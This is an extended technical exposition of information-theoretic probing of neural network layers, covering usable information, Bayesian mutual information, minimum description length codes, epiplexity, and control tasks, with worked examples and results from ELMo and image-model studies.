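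Usable information can also measure the similarity of whole representations. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) predict each of two layers from the other using a chosen family of functions. Their similarity score is the share of variance explained, taken from whichever direction gives the lower value. This score is usable information on a scale from 0 to 1, because usable information becomes explained variance when the predictions are normal distributions of fixed width. They compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image models. Similarity was lowest when the functions could only rotate a layer, higher when they could also rescale it, and higher still when they could be any linear map with a constant term.

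They also checked two common measures that involve no trained predictor. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the patterns of similarity between inputs in the two layers, and representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the rank order of the distances between inputs. Both agreed closely with the score for rotations and rescaling, which accounted for 94% of the variance in CKA and 91% in RSA. The study included no transformers, and this check covered only fully connected networks. For those networks, the results suggest that anyone who reports a CKA score has implicitly chosen a predictive family.

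### Does the choice of family decide the answer?

One objection to usable information is that a researcher can get almost any answer by choosing the family of predictors. For example, the two XOR activations provide 0 bits to logistic regression and 1 bit to a family that can multiply them.

Even two linear families can extract different amounts of usable information from the same activations. The rule "answer 1 if $A+B$ is at least 1" is linear and gives the right label in three of the four cases. Consider a family that applies a threshold to a weighted sum and can assign any probability to each side. With this rule's threshold, the label is certain when both bits are 0. In the other three cases, the label is 1 with probability 2/3, which leaves $h(1/3)=0.92$ bits of uncertainty. The average loss is $0.75\times0.92=0.69$ bits, so this family extracts 0.31 bits, while logistic regression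 extracts none.

The choice of family can also change which of two layers ranks higher. Compare the XOR layer with a layer that has a single unit matching the label 90% of the time. The single unit provides 0.53 bits to either family, so its layer ranks first under logistic regression and second under the family that can multiply.

Xu and colleagues consider it an advantage that the measure makes its assumptions explicit. Almudévar and Ortega likewise call the choice of family a "design freedom" for practitioners with a particular application in mind. This freedom suits an engineer who plans to attach a linear monitor to a layer, because the linear family is then the right one by definition. It doesn't help someone who wants to know what information the network itself can use. The best guide to that is the computation that follows the layer. In a standard image classifier, the last hidden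 layer feeds a linear map and a softmax, so the network itself applies logistic regression to that layer. A middle layer feeds all the later layers, so a linear probe's failure there is weak evidence that they can't use the category.

Researchers can also report usable information for several families of probes, each containing the one before. As long as every family can output the base rates, usable information never falls as the family grows. If a category has 0 bits of usable information with linear probes and 1 bit with quadratic ones, the two results together show that extracting it requires products of activations. But probe size is a poor guide to how hard the information is to extract. As Pimentel and colleagues note, a network with a single hidden layer can represent any function if the layer is wide enough.

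Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, consider it arbitrary to restrict probes to linear ones, and limit the data instead. Their reader is a Bayesian agent, who starts with a prior belief about the parameters of a predictor and updates it on a set $d_N$ of $N$ labelled examples. *Bayesian mutual information* is

$$I_\theta(R\to Y\mid d_N) = H_\theta(Y\mid d_N) - H_\theta(Y\mid R,d_N),$$

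where each $H_\theta$ is the cross-entropy, on new inputs, of the agent's predictions after seeing the $N$ examples. With more and more data, and under some technical conditions, it approaches $I(Y;R)$ if the agent's predictors include the true probabilities, and $I_{\mathcal V}(R\to Y)$ if they don't. With limited data, processing can increase it, as with usable information.

Unlike usable information, Bayesian mutual information can be negative. Suppose an agent starts out believing that a unit matches the label "bird" two thirds of the time, but the two are unrelated and the label is balanced. Before the agent has seen any examples, its loss is 1.085 bits with the unit and 1 bit without it. The Bayesian mutual information is therefore −0.085 bits, because the unit makes this agent's predictions worse.

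Pimentel and Cotterell computed the measure for parts of speech and dependency labels in Basque, English, Marathi and Turkish. For each task they used 50 training sets, ranging from a single example to the full annotated collection. They compared three language models (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) with fastText and with random vectors that only identify each word. For English, ALBERT's vectors made the most information available when data was plentiful. With very few examples, all three language models scored below zero on English dependency labels, while fastText scored above zero. On parts of speech, the random vectors scored far below fastText with little data and slowly approached it as data increased. This is expected, because both identify the word and so carry the same mutual information.

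Under this approach, the researcher must still make an arbitrary choice of predictors, and now of a prior as well, which matters most when examples are few. Pimentel and Cotterell attribute the negative values to high-dimensional vectors combined with a weak prior. They also replaced the full Bayesian calculation, which is intractable for neural networks, with a single best-fitting network. A single network tends to be more confident than an average over all the plausible ones, so this shortcut may explain some of the negative values. The advantage of the approach is that its results form a curve, which shows how many examples a reader needs before it can identify the category. The random vectors and fastText differ only in how fast their curves rise, so a measurement taken only at the far end of the curves, where examples are plentiful, could not distinguish them.

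## Measuring description length

Description length is measured by constructing a code for the labels and counting the bits. It adds up the whole learning curve, so a category that a probe can learn from a few examples scores better than one that takes many.

### What a working code proves

Suppose a sender has the representations and labels of 1,600 photographs, and a receiver has only the representations. They agree in advance on a decoding program. The sender then transmits a message of $L(Y\mid R)$ bits, and the receiver's program turns the message and the representations into the full list of labels. The message and the decoder together are a program that outputs $Y$ when given $R$. So although nobody can compute the Kolmogorov complexity $K(Y\mid R)$, every working code gives an upper bound on it:

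$$K(Y\mid R) \le L(Y\mid R) + c,$$

where $c$ is the length of the decoder. If the decoder has to train a neural network, $c$ can easily exceed 1,600 bits. Researchers usually leave it out, which does no harm when they compare two layers using the same decoder.

A short message is evidence of structure even without $c$, provided that the sender and receiver fixed the code before seeing the labels. If the labels were fair coin flips unrelated to the activations, the chance that such a code saved $b$ bits or more would be at most $2^{-b}$, by the same counting argument as for short programs. For 20 bits, that is less than one in a million. A long message is only weak evidence against structure, because the code may be unable to exploit a connection that exists. For example, a linear probe cannot represent an exclusive-or of two features.

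Savings should be measured against a baseline that accounts for how common each category is. With $K$ categories, a *uniform code* uses $\log_2 K$ bits for every label, or 1,600 bits for 1,600 binary labels. If only 5% of the photographs show birds, a code that uses this base rate and ignores the activations needs 458 bits. A good check is to repeat the whole procedure with a blank input in place of the representation, and to count only the savings beyond what the blank input achieves.

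### Sending the predictor first

The sender could train a probe, transmit its weights $\theta$, and then transmit the labels using the probe's probabilities. This is a *two-part code*:

$$L_{\text{two-part}} = L_{\text{param}}(\theta) - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p_\theta(y_i\mid r_i).$$

A two-part code works well for very simple predictors. Suppose a threshold on one unit identifies birds with a 10% error rate. Specifying the unit among 2,048 takes 11 bits, the direction of the threshold 1 bit, its position among 256 levels 8 bits, and the error rate among 64 levels 6 bits. Encoding the 1,600 labels then takes $1{,}600\times h(0.1)\approx750$ bits, for a total of 776.

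An ordinary probe's weights take far more bits to send than the labels do. A logistic regression on 2,048 activations has 2,049 parameters, which take 65,568 bits at the usual 32 bits each, or 41 times the length of the uniform code for the labels. Blier and Ollivier (2018) found in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* that even after compression with methods designed to fit networks on mobile phones, the weights take more bits than the labels of standard image collections. A more compact scheme trains the network only within a random low-dimensional subspace of the weights, which the receiver can reproduce from a shared random seed. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 290 coordinates in this subspace were enough for 90% accuracy. They take 9,280 bits, compared with 199,000 for the labels under a uniform code, but the 9,280 bits don't include those needed to encode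 the labels with the trained network.

Most weights don't need 32 bits, because rounding them hardly changes the predictions. The *variational code* exploits this by sending a distribution over weights. The sender and receiver agree on a prior distribution $\alpha$, and the sender chooses a distribution $\beta$ that fits the labels. The codelength is

$$L_{\text{var}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha) + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[-\log_2 p_\theta(y_i\mid r_i)\big].$$

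The first term is the cost of the model and the second is the expected cost of the labels.

The *bits back* argument shows why the model adds only the KL divergence to the description length. The sender picks one set of weights from $\beta$, using the bits of an unrelated message as the source of randomness. She encodes these weights with the prior, which takes $-\log_2\alpha(\theta)$ bits plus an allowance for precision, and then encodes the labels. Once the receiver has all the labels, he can repeat the sender's optimisation to obtain $\beta$. From $\beta$ and the weights, he can recover the random bits she used. These $-\log_2\beta(\theta)$ bits, plus the same allowance for precision, are part of the unrelated message, so they don't count towards the model's description length. The average net length is $\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}[\log_2\beta(\theta)-\log_2\alpha(\theta)]$, which is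 the KL divergence.

If the prior and $\beta$ are both normal, with standard deviations $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma$, and the weight has mean 0 under the prior and $\mu$ under $\beta$, the cost of that weight is

$$\log_2\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2+\mu^2-\sigma_0^2}{2\sigma_0^2\ln 2}\text{ bits}.$$

With $\sigma_0=1$, $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$, this comes to 3.3 bits instead of 32. A weight that the labels don't constrain can keep its prior distribution, which adds no bits.

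### The online code

The receiver can also train the probe himself if he gets the labels one block at a time. This method, called the *online* or *prequential* code, transmits no weights. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed both this code and the variational code for measuring what language models represent.

1. The sender and receiver agree on the order of the examples, the block ends $t_1<t_2<\dots<t_S=n$, the probe's architecture, the training procedure and the random seed.
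2. The sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels with the uniform code.
3. Both train a probe on all the labels sent so far. Since they use the same data, procedure and seed, they get the same weights.
4. The sender encodes the next block of labels with this probe's probabilities. The receiver decodes them with his own copy.
5. Both add the new block to their training data and go back to step 3, until all the labels have been sent.

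The codelength is

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{s=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{i=t_s+1}^{t_{s+1}}\log_2 p_{\theta_s}(y_i\mid r_i),$$

where $\theta_s$ are the weights after training on the first $t_s$ labels. In practice nobody sends anything. Researchers train the probe on growing subsets of the data, measure its loss on each new block before training on it, and add up the losses. A probe gains nothing from memorising, because its loss on a block never comes from weights trained on that block.

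Suppose researchers apply this to two layers of a network, with 1,600 balanced binary labels and blocks that end at 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600.

| Labels | Late layer, bits per label | Late layer, bits | Early layer, bits per label | Early layer, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.50 | 50 | 0.95 | 95 |
| 201–400 | 0.30 | 60 | 0.80 | 160 |
| 401–800 | 0.20 | 80 | 0.50 | 200 |
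| 801–1,600 | 0.15 | 120 | 0.15 | 120 |
| Total | | 410 | | 675 |

The last probe reaches a loss of 0.15 bits on both layers, so final loss alone does not distinguish them. Their description lengths differ by 265 bits because a probe on the early layer needs more examples before it can predict the category.

Blier and Ollivier divide an online codelength into two parts, as do Voita and Titov. The label part is the number of bits needed to send the labels to a receiver who already has the final probe, and the model part is the rest. If the final loss is 0.15 bits per label, the label part is $1{,}600\times0.15=240$ bits for either layer. The model part is then 170 bits for the late layer and 435 for the early one.

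The totals are more reliable than this split. In the example, 0.15 is the loss of a probe trained on 800 labels, and a probe trained on all 1,600 would probably have a slightly lower loss. If we measured the final loss on the training data, a probe that memorised the labels would have a label cost of zero, and all 410 bits would count as model cost. The first block also adds 85 bits to each model cost, half of the late layer's total, only because the sender transmitted it without a probe.

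Codelengths are comparable only when they cover the same number of labels. If both layers stayed at 0.15 bits per label up to 16,000 labels, the totals would be 2,570 and 2,835 bits. The gap would still be 265 bits, but the early layer's codelength would be 10% longer instead of 65%.

Since no code has an average length below the conditional entropy of the labels, the savings also give a lower bound on mutual information. This bound is $(1{,}600-410)/1{,}600=0.74$ bits per label for the late layer and 0.58 for the early layer. The final loss alone gives a bound of 0.85 for both. The codelength gives a weaker bound because it includes the bits needed to find the predictor.

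### Choices that change the number

The block schedule strongly affects the result. With only two blocks, ending at 800 and 1,600, both layers would get $800+120=920$ bits, which would hide the difference between them. Voita and Titov start with 0.1% of the data and roughly double the total each time. Doubling also requires little computation, because the four training sets in the example add up to 1,500 labels, fewer than the full data set contains. In *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching*, Li, Bornschein and Hutter (2023) avoid blocks by updating the probe continually on a mixture of new and old examples, and cite earlier work in which this gave shorter codes.

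The order of the examples should be random. If all 800 birds came first, a probe trained on them might give "bird" a probability of 99.99% on everything, and the 800 other photographs would take more than 10,000 bits. The sender also mustn't choose the order after seeing the labels, since the order could then convey them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that different random orders give different codelengths, but report that this caused little trouble in practice. Averaging over several shuffles shows how large the effect is. Near-duplicates, such as ten frames of one heron, belong in a single block. If they are split across blocks, the code is still valid, but its length is weak evidence of whether the probe could recognise other birds.

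Random seeds and hyperparameters are a minor concern because the sender can transmit them. Choosing the best of 16 seeds adds 4 bits, and choosing separately for each of the four trained probes adds 16 bits in total. Researchers who pick the shortest codelength should add these bits to it.

Early stopping needs more care because the receiver has to stop training when the sender does. Voita and Titov's standard training procedure uses the loss on a separate development set to decide when to stop. In their main experiment on parts of speech, that set has 40,117 labelled words, while the first training block has about 950. A receiver would need the development labels too, and sending them with a uniform code for 45 tags would take about 220,000 bits. Comparisons between layers can still be fair, because every layer uses the same development set, but the totals understate the strict codelength.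 The sender and receiver could instead set aside some of the labels already sent, or the sender could transmit the number of training passes. Blier and Ollivier transmit the number, which takes 3.3 bits per block because they allow at most ten passes.

Poor calibration increases the description length most in the early blocks, because a probe with 2,048 inputs and only 100 training examples tends to be overconfident. Suppose it gets 90 of the next 100 labels right but always gives its answer a probability of 99.99%. Encoding the ten labels it gets wrong takes 133 bits, while the uniform code needs only 100 bits for the whole block. A calibrated probe with the same answers would need 47 bits for the block. A simple fix is to mix the probe's probabilities with a small share of the uniform distribution. With a 2% share, the same block takes about 68 bits. Li and colleagues use *label smoothing*,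 which trains the probe to give slightly less extreme probabilities.

The main choice in the variational code is the prior. Blier and Ollivier chose a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05 to make the codes short. Voita and Titov used a prior that favours removing whole neurons, so their method also shows how large a probe the category needs.

### How loose the variational code can be

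Blier and Ollivier were surprised to find that variational training did not produce a short code, even though it directly minimises the variational codelength. They encoded the labels of the 60,000 MNIST digits and of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, for a receiver who has the images. The whole network served as the probe, with no frozen representation. The table gives their shortest codes in thousands of bits.

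| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199 | 166 |
| Variational | 24.1 | 89.0 |
| Online | 4.1 | 45.3 |
| Online, switching between models | 4.05 | 34.6 |

(One of their tables gives 22.2 for the variational code on MNIST, but the text and another table have 24.1.)

The online code was about one-sixth as long as the variational code on MNIST and half as long on CIFAR-10. Part of the gap arises because the shortest variational codes used smaller networks, which also predicted worse. The best network for the online code classified 93% of new CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, while the best one for the variational code classified about 62% correctly.

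The excess can be written down exactly. A *Bayesian code* predicts the labels by averaging over all possible weights, weighted by the prior, and its length is $L_{\text{Bayes}}$. The variational code is longer by the divergence between $\beta$ and the true posterior, which is the distribution over weights that Bayes' rule gives after seeing the labels:

$$L_{\text{var}} = L_{\text{Bayes}} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\beta\,\|\,p(\theta\mid r_{1:n},y_{1:n})\big).$$

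Blier and Ollivier suggest that training may fail to find the best $\beta$, or that no $\beta$ in the chosen class is close to the posterior. Their class treated all the weights as independent and normal. The exact Bayesian code might also be longer than the online one. They doubt that the prior is the cause, since several normal priors gave similar results.

In theory, all these codes should agree for large data sets. Under strong assumptions, the two-part, Bayesian and online codes all approach

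$$nH(Y\mid R)+\frac d2\log_2 n$$

bits, where $d$ is the number of parameters. But for 1,600 labels and a logistic probe with 2,049 parameters, the second term is about 10,900 bits, almost seven times the cost of sending the labels with no probe at all. The formula describes a regime with far more labels than most probing studies have, and, as Blier and Ollivier point out, deep networks don't satisfy its assumptions anyway.

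Voita and Titov found that the two codes gave similar codelengths for language tasks, and speculated that the gap Blier and Ollivier found was due to their particular variational method. That is plausible, but the two studies also differ in data and network size, and neither isolates the cause. Both codelengths are valid upper bounds, so a long variational code on its own is weak evidence against a category, and a researcher who computes both can report the shorter one, plus 1 bit to identify the code.

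The variational code handles random labels well. Blier and Ollivier gave MNIST random labels, which a network with three hidden layers can memorise completely under ordinary training. Under variational training, the codelength settled at that of the uniform code, and the weights contained no information. With the true labels, the weights accounted for about half of the description length.

### Switching between probes

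Large networks often predict badly from few examples and well from many. In Blier and Ollivier's experiment on CIFAR-10, their best network encoded new labels in fewer bits than the uniform code after about 1,000 examples, but its total code length only caught up after 5,000. Using a different predictor for the early blocks avoids this *catch-up* problem. Blier and Ollivier chose the best model for each block and transmitted the choice, which shortened their CIFAR-10 code by more than 10,000 bits.

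Li and colleagues let the code switch after any label. They use several probes, which they call readouts, ranging from a linear one to networks with several hidden layers. The receiver keeps a weight for each probe, expressing how likely it is to be the right one to use next. For each label:

1. The code's prediction is the average of the probes' predictions, using these weights.
2. The sender transmits the label with that prediction. Both sides then multiply each probe's weight by the probability it gave to the label, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
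3. A small fraction $\alpha_t=(m-1)/t$ of the total weight is shared out equally among the probes, where $t$ is the position in the sequence and $m$ controls how readily the code switches. A probe that did badly at first can therefore recover.
4. Both sides train every probe on the new label.

The result is the same as averaging over every possible sequence of probes $k_1,\dots,k_n$:

$$L_{\text{switch}} = -\log_2\sum_{k_1,\dots,k_n}\;\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(k_t\mid k_{t-1})\,p_{k_t}(y_t\mid r_t).$$

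Here $p_k$ is probe $k$'s prediction after training on the earlier labels, and $P(k_t\mid k_{t-1})$ is the probability of moving from one probe to another.

In the earlier example with 1,600 labels, a linear probe might have losses of 0.5, 0.35, 0.3 and 0.3 bits per label on the blocks after the first, and a larger network 1.1, 0.6, 0.25 and 0.1. The linear probe alone gives 580 bits and the network alone 510. Using the linear probe for the first 400 labels and the network for the rest gives 400 bits. With $m=2$, the sequence that makes this one switch has a probability of about $2^{-16}$, so the switching code takes at most about 416 bits. This bound holds for any data because the sum always includes the best sequence. Li and colleagues also prove a bound on the bits needed to learn the probes' weights, but they acknowledge that it assumes a class of models that excludes neural networks.

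Li and colleagues compared image models on 19 classification data sets, using probes with up to seven hidden layers. The ranking of six models changed with the method: a supervised ResNet-50 came third by linear-probe accuracy, fifth by the accuracy of the best nonlinear probe and last by codelength. They take this as a reason to combine probes. However, no two models that changed places differed significantly by their own test, which weakens the evidence.

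Which probe the code used is more informative. For ordinary photographs, it mostly used a linear probe or a network with one hidden layer, while for tasks such as counting objects or judging distances it usually used a deeper network. The models hold some of the information needed for those tasks in a form that simple probes can't use well, and switching between probes reveals this without requiring researchers to choose a single probe in advance. However, they still have to choose the list of candidates, and information in a format that none of those probes can read will still give a long code.

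### Epiplexity

The label cost and the model cost answer different questions. Finzi and colleagues turn the distinction into a general measure of what an observer with limited computation can learn from data. They consider programs $P$ that predict the labels within a time limit $T$, and select the one with the shortest two-part description:

$$P^\star=\arg\min_{P}\Big\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 P(Y\mid R)\big]\Big\}.$$

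Here $Y$ and $R$ stand for the whole data set. The length of the best program, $S_T(Y\mid R)=|P^\star|$, is the *epiplexity*, which measures the learnable structure. The expected number of bits needed to encode the labels with that program, $H_T(Y\mid R)=\mathbb{E}[-\log_2P^\star(Y\mid R)]$, is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what stays unpredictable within the time limit.

Pseudorandom labels show why the time limit matters. Their Kolmogorov complexity is low, but Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer restricted to reasonably fast programs, $n$ such labels have a time-bounded entropy of almost $n$ bits and an almost constant epiplexity.

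They also trained language models to predict the outcome of elementary cellular automata. These are rows of black or white cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its own and its two neighbours' current colours. The models saw a random row of 64 cells and predicted the row 48 steps later, under three rules that are equally short to write down. Under rule 15, which produces simple repeating patterns, the loss fell quickly to its minimum, and the time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30, the loss never improved, so the time-bounded entropy was high and the epiplexity low. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as the models trained, and the epiplexity was high.

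The simplest estimate of epiplexity is the area between the loss curve and the final loss, which is how we got 170 and 435 bits for the models. Finzi and colleagues warn that this estimate isn't rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another and relies on an identity that holds for Kolmogorov complexity but not for programs with a time limit. They also give a stricter method, *requential coding*, in which a student network learns from examples that a teacher network generates. The sender encodes these examples using the student's predictions, which takes roughly as many bits at each step as the KL divergence between teacher and student. This yields an explicit code for the trained student. Requential coding is two to ten times slower than the simple estimate, and its values are typically several times smaller. The two methods usually rank data sets similarly, so the 170 and 435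 bits are more reliable as a ranking than as amounts.

Finzi and colleagues want a measure for choosing training data, and they favor high epiplexity because a network can learn a lot from such data. For a category in a representation, high epiplexity means that the best program for predicting the labels from the activations is long. If one unit identifies birds perfectly, that program is very short, and epiplexity and time-bounded entropy are both close to zero. If the activations have nothing to do with birds, the best program is also very short, since it assigns every label its base rate, but the time-bounded entropy is close to the number of bits needed to encode the labels without the activations. Low epiplexity therefore doesn't distinguish an easily readable category from an absent one unless the time-bounded entropy is also given.

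The epiplexity of the activations themselves, $S_T(R)$, is even less informative about a particular category. It measures all the structure that the observer can learn, whether or not that structure is relevant to a given task, as Finzi and colleagues stress. A layer could score highly because it encodes textures, lighting and backgrounds, even if it encodes nothing about birds. The conditional epiplexity of a chosen label, $S_T(Y\mid R)$, is specific to that label, but it is still only the length of a program. Two programs of equal length may predict the same labels, one from the shape of a wing and the other from the branch beneath the bird.

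## Description length and probe accuracy compared

Suppose a probe labels words by part of speech with 97% accuracy from a language model's activations. The activations may already group words into nouns, verbs and so on. Or they may only identify each word, and the probe may have learned from its training labels that "walk" is usually a verb. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, argued that accuracy can't distinguish these cases, because a strong probe may learn the task itself. They proposed comparing the probe's accuracy with its accuracy on a meaningless task. Voita and Titov later proposed codelength as a better solution.

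### Control tasks and selectivity

A *control task* for part of speech works as follows.

1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw a tag at random, with the same frequencies as the real tags.
2. Give every occurrence of the word this tag, whatever the sentence.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the random tags, and test it on new sentences.

The random tags are unrelated to grammar, so the probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. It can do no better than chance on words that were not in its training data. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

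Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. Its embedding layer (layer 0) gives a word the same vector in every sentence, and the two layers above it use context. A linear probe on layer 1 predicted 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones correctly, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer therefore added 0.1 points to part-of-speech accuracy and 21.6 points to memorisation of the random tags. Shrinking it to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and left accuracy on the real tags at 97.2%. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the usual way to restrain probes at the time, but it did not make this probe more selective.

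The most selective probe is not always the most accurate. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. In the control task, each word always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe, which multiplies the two words' vectors through a single matrix, found 89.0% of the real links and had a selectivity of 6.6. A probe with a hidden layer found 92.3%, but its selectivity was −0.7. A researcher who chooses the bilinear probe for its selectivity might miss syntactic information that it can't extract, as Hewitt and Liang acknowledge.

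Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2 (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on layer 2 (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from layer 1, which is closer to the embeddings, and that probes on that layer use word identity as a shortcut for predicting part of speech.

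### What selectivity measures

Low selectivity can mean that a layer makes words easy to recognise, so it doesn't show that a category is absent. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Selectivity would have ranked it as the worst probe in the comparison, although another experiment in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to the mistaken assumption that a representation cannot contain the answers to a random task. It can contain them because the random tag is a function of the word, and the vector usually identifies the word.

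Zhu and Rudzicz, in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, analyse the dispute in bits. A probe's cross-entropy is

$$H_q(Y\mid R) = H(Y) - I(Y;R) + D,$$

where $D$ is the average KL divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. A low loss therefore requires a large $I(Y;R)$, a small $D$ or both, and Zhu and Rudzicz equate a small $D$ with the probe having learned the task. They conclude that Hewitt and Liang's distinction is valid, against Pimentel and colleagues, who had called it a false dichotomy. The algebra is right, but it doesn't refute the case for using the best-performing probe. $D$ can't fall below zero, so a probe that has "learned the task" perfectly reports the true mutual information and no more.

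Their other argument compares control tasks with control functions, which remove part of the representation and leave the labels alone. Let $Y_c$ be the random label and $D_c$ the divergence of the probe trained on it. Selectivity in bits is the loss on the control task minus the loss on the real one:

$$H_{q_c}(Y_c\mid R) - H_q(Y\mid R) = \big[H(Y_c) - I(Y_c;R) + D_c\big] - \big[H(Y) - I(Y;R) + D\big].$$

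If the random labels are independent of the representation and as varied as the real ones, this equals $I(Y;R) + D_c - D$. The estimated gain over a control function is also a true quantity plus the difference between two divergences that nobody can compute. Zhu and Rudzicz therefore call the two approaches equivalent if the randomisation is perfect.

Hewitt and Liang's random labels don't meet this condition, because they follow the word. If each vector identifies its word, $I(Y_c;R)$ equals $H(Y_c)$, and the expression becomes

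$$D_c - D - H(Y\mid R).$$

With perfect probes, both divergences would be zero and selectivity could not be positive. Selectivity is positive only when the probe is further from perfect on the random task than on the real one. It therefore measures how much harder it is for a given probe, with a given amount of data, to memorise arbitrary labels than to learn the real ones. This difference is useful to know, but it is not the information gained over a control.

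The experimental evidence for equivalence is weak too. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes for part of speech in English, French and Spanish with more than 10,000 combinations of settings, and ranked the combinations by selectivity and by gain. The correlation between the two rankings, which would be 1 if they were identical and 0 if they were unrelated, was between 0.09 and 0.16. The correlation between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion was similarly low, at 0.06 to 0.18. Zhu and Rudzicz describe the first result as high agreement because it is on a par with the second, but the more natural conclusion is that none of these criteria agree much about which probe is best.

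### Codelength on real and random tags

Voita and Titov argued that codelength makes it unnecessary to tune the probe for selectivity. They probed ELMo on Hewitt and Liang's task, with about 950,000 labelled words for training. Their probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units and was known to have low selectivity. For each ELMo layer, they measured accuracy and the length of the online code, which sends the labels in blocks and retrains the probe after each one.

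| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags (kilobits) | Online code, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took 75% more bits to encode. Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with ten probe architectures. On the embedding layer, eight of the ten were more accurate on the random tags, all except the two with only 50 hidden units per layer, but all ten gave a shorter codelength for the real tags. On layers 1 and 2, all ten were also more accurate on the real tags.

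In those eight cases, the higher accuracy on random tags reflects a true difference in information, so Voita and Titov are too harsh in calling accuracy wrong. The embedding layer gives "love" the same vector whether it is a noun or a verb, so the vector can't determine the real tag, but it does determine the random one. The code for the random tags is longer because the probe has to learn thousands of unrelated word-tag pairs, whereas the real tags follow patterns that many words share.

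If the vocabulary stayed fixed while the text kept growing, even the codelength would eventually be shorter for random tags than for real ones. The code for random tags would almost stop growing once the probe had memorised them all, while each ambiguous word would still add to the code for real tags.

The variational code, which directly includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, gave the same ranking in every setting. It also removes unneeded hidden units. On layer 1, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, while the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260. Training with this code therefore sets the probe's size, whereas Hewitt and Liang had searched by hand for a probe small enough to be selective.

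Voita and Titov describe codelength as stable across probe settings. On layer 1, this was true of the real tags, whose codelength stayed between 87 and 96 kilobits in all ten settings, but the codelength of the random tags ranged from 477 to 790 kilobits. The real tags always had the shorter codelength, but the difference between the two would have depended heavily on the probe.

Codelength was most useful for comparing layers 1 and 2. The probe's accuracy was 97.48% on layer 1 and 97.31% on layer 2 with one random seed, and 97.38% and 97.48% with another, so the ranking depended on the seed. Over five seeds, the codelength for the real tags was clearly shorter on layer 1. Selectivity, however, is higher on layer 2. The random tags also have a shorter code on layer 1, which fits Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that words are easier to identify there. Part of layer 1's advantage on the real tags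 may therefore come from recognising words rather than from any encoding of grammar.

### Trained and untrained layers

Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy in which they replaced all the weights above the embedding layer with random matrices. They used seven tasks, and for part of speech they used a different, larger set of labelled words. The table gives the results for layer 1.

| Task | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, random weights | Online code, trained (kilobits) | Online code, random weights (kilobits) |
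|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8% | 95.7% | 192 | 294 |
| Type of phrase | 86.4% | 77.6% | 570 | 1,081 |
| Grammatical relation | 94.0% | 90.3% | 74 | 106 |
| Type of named entity | 95.0% | 93.5% | 27 | 35 |
| Semantic role (who did what) | 91.9% | 84.4% | 212 | 365 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 92.9% | 90.7% | 51 | 65 |
| Semantic relation | 75.2% | 69.1% | 8.8 | 11.8 |

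Encoding the part-of-speech labels took 462 kilobits using the embedding layer alone, 294 with random weights, and 192 with trained weights. Random weights shortened the code because even random mixing brings in some information about neighbouring words.

Accuracy is higher for the trained layer than for the random one in all seven tasks, although Voita and Titov present these results as a case where codelength reveals a difference that accuracy obscures. The difference in accuracy looks small mainly because percentages near 100 look alike. With random weights, the error rate for part of speech almost doubles, from 2.2% to 4.3%, while the codelength grows by about half. In the other six tasks, random weights multiply the errors by 1.2 to 1.9 and the codelength by 1.3 to 1.9, so error rates would have shown much the same difference. On layer 2, one variational result was better with random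 weights. Deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing took 56.8 kilobits with the trained weights and 54.3 with the random ones, and the variational probe was also slightly less accurate with the trained weights (90.29% against 90.45%). For the same task, the standard probe was more accurate and the online code was shorter with the trained weights.

### Rankings that depend on the number of labels

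A codelength is computed for a particular number of labels, and which of two layers has the shorter code can change as that number grows. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) raise this objection to both codelength and accuracy in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*. Suppose a probe on layer A needs 170 bits to learn a category and 0.15 bits for each label, while a probe on layer B needs 435 bits and 0.10 bits for each label. For $n$ labels the codelengths are $170+0.15n$ and $435+0.10n$, which are equal at 5,300 labels. Layer A has the shorter code with 1,600 labels (410 bits against 595), and layer B has the shorter code with 16,000 (2,035 bits against 2,570).

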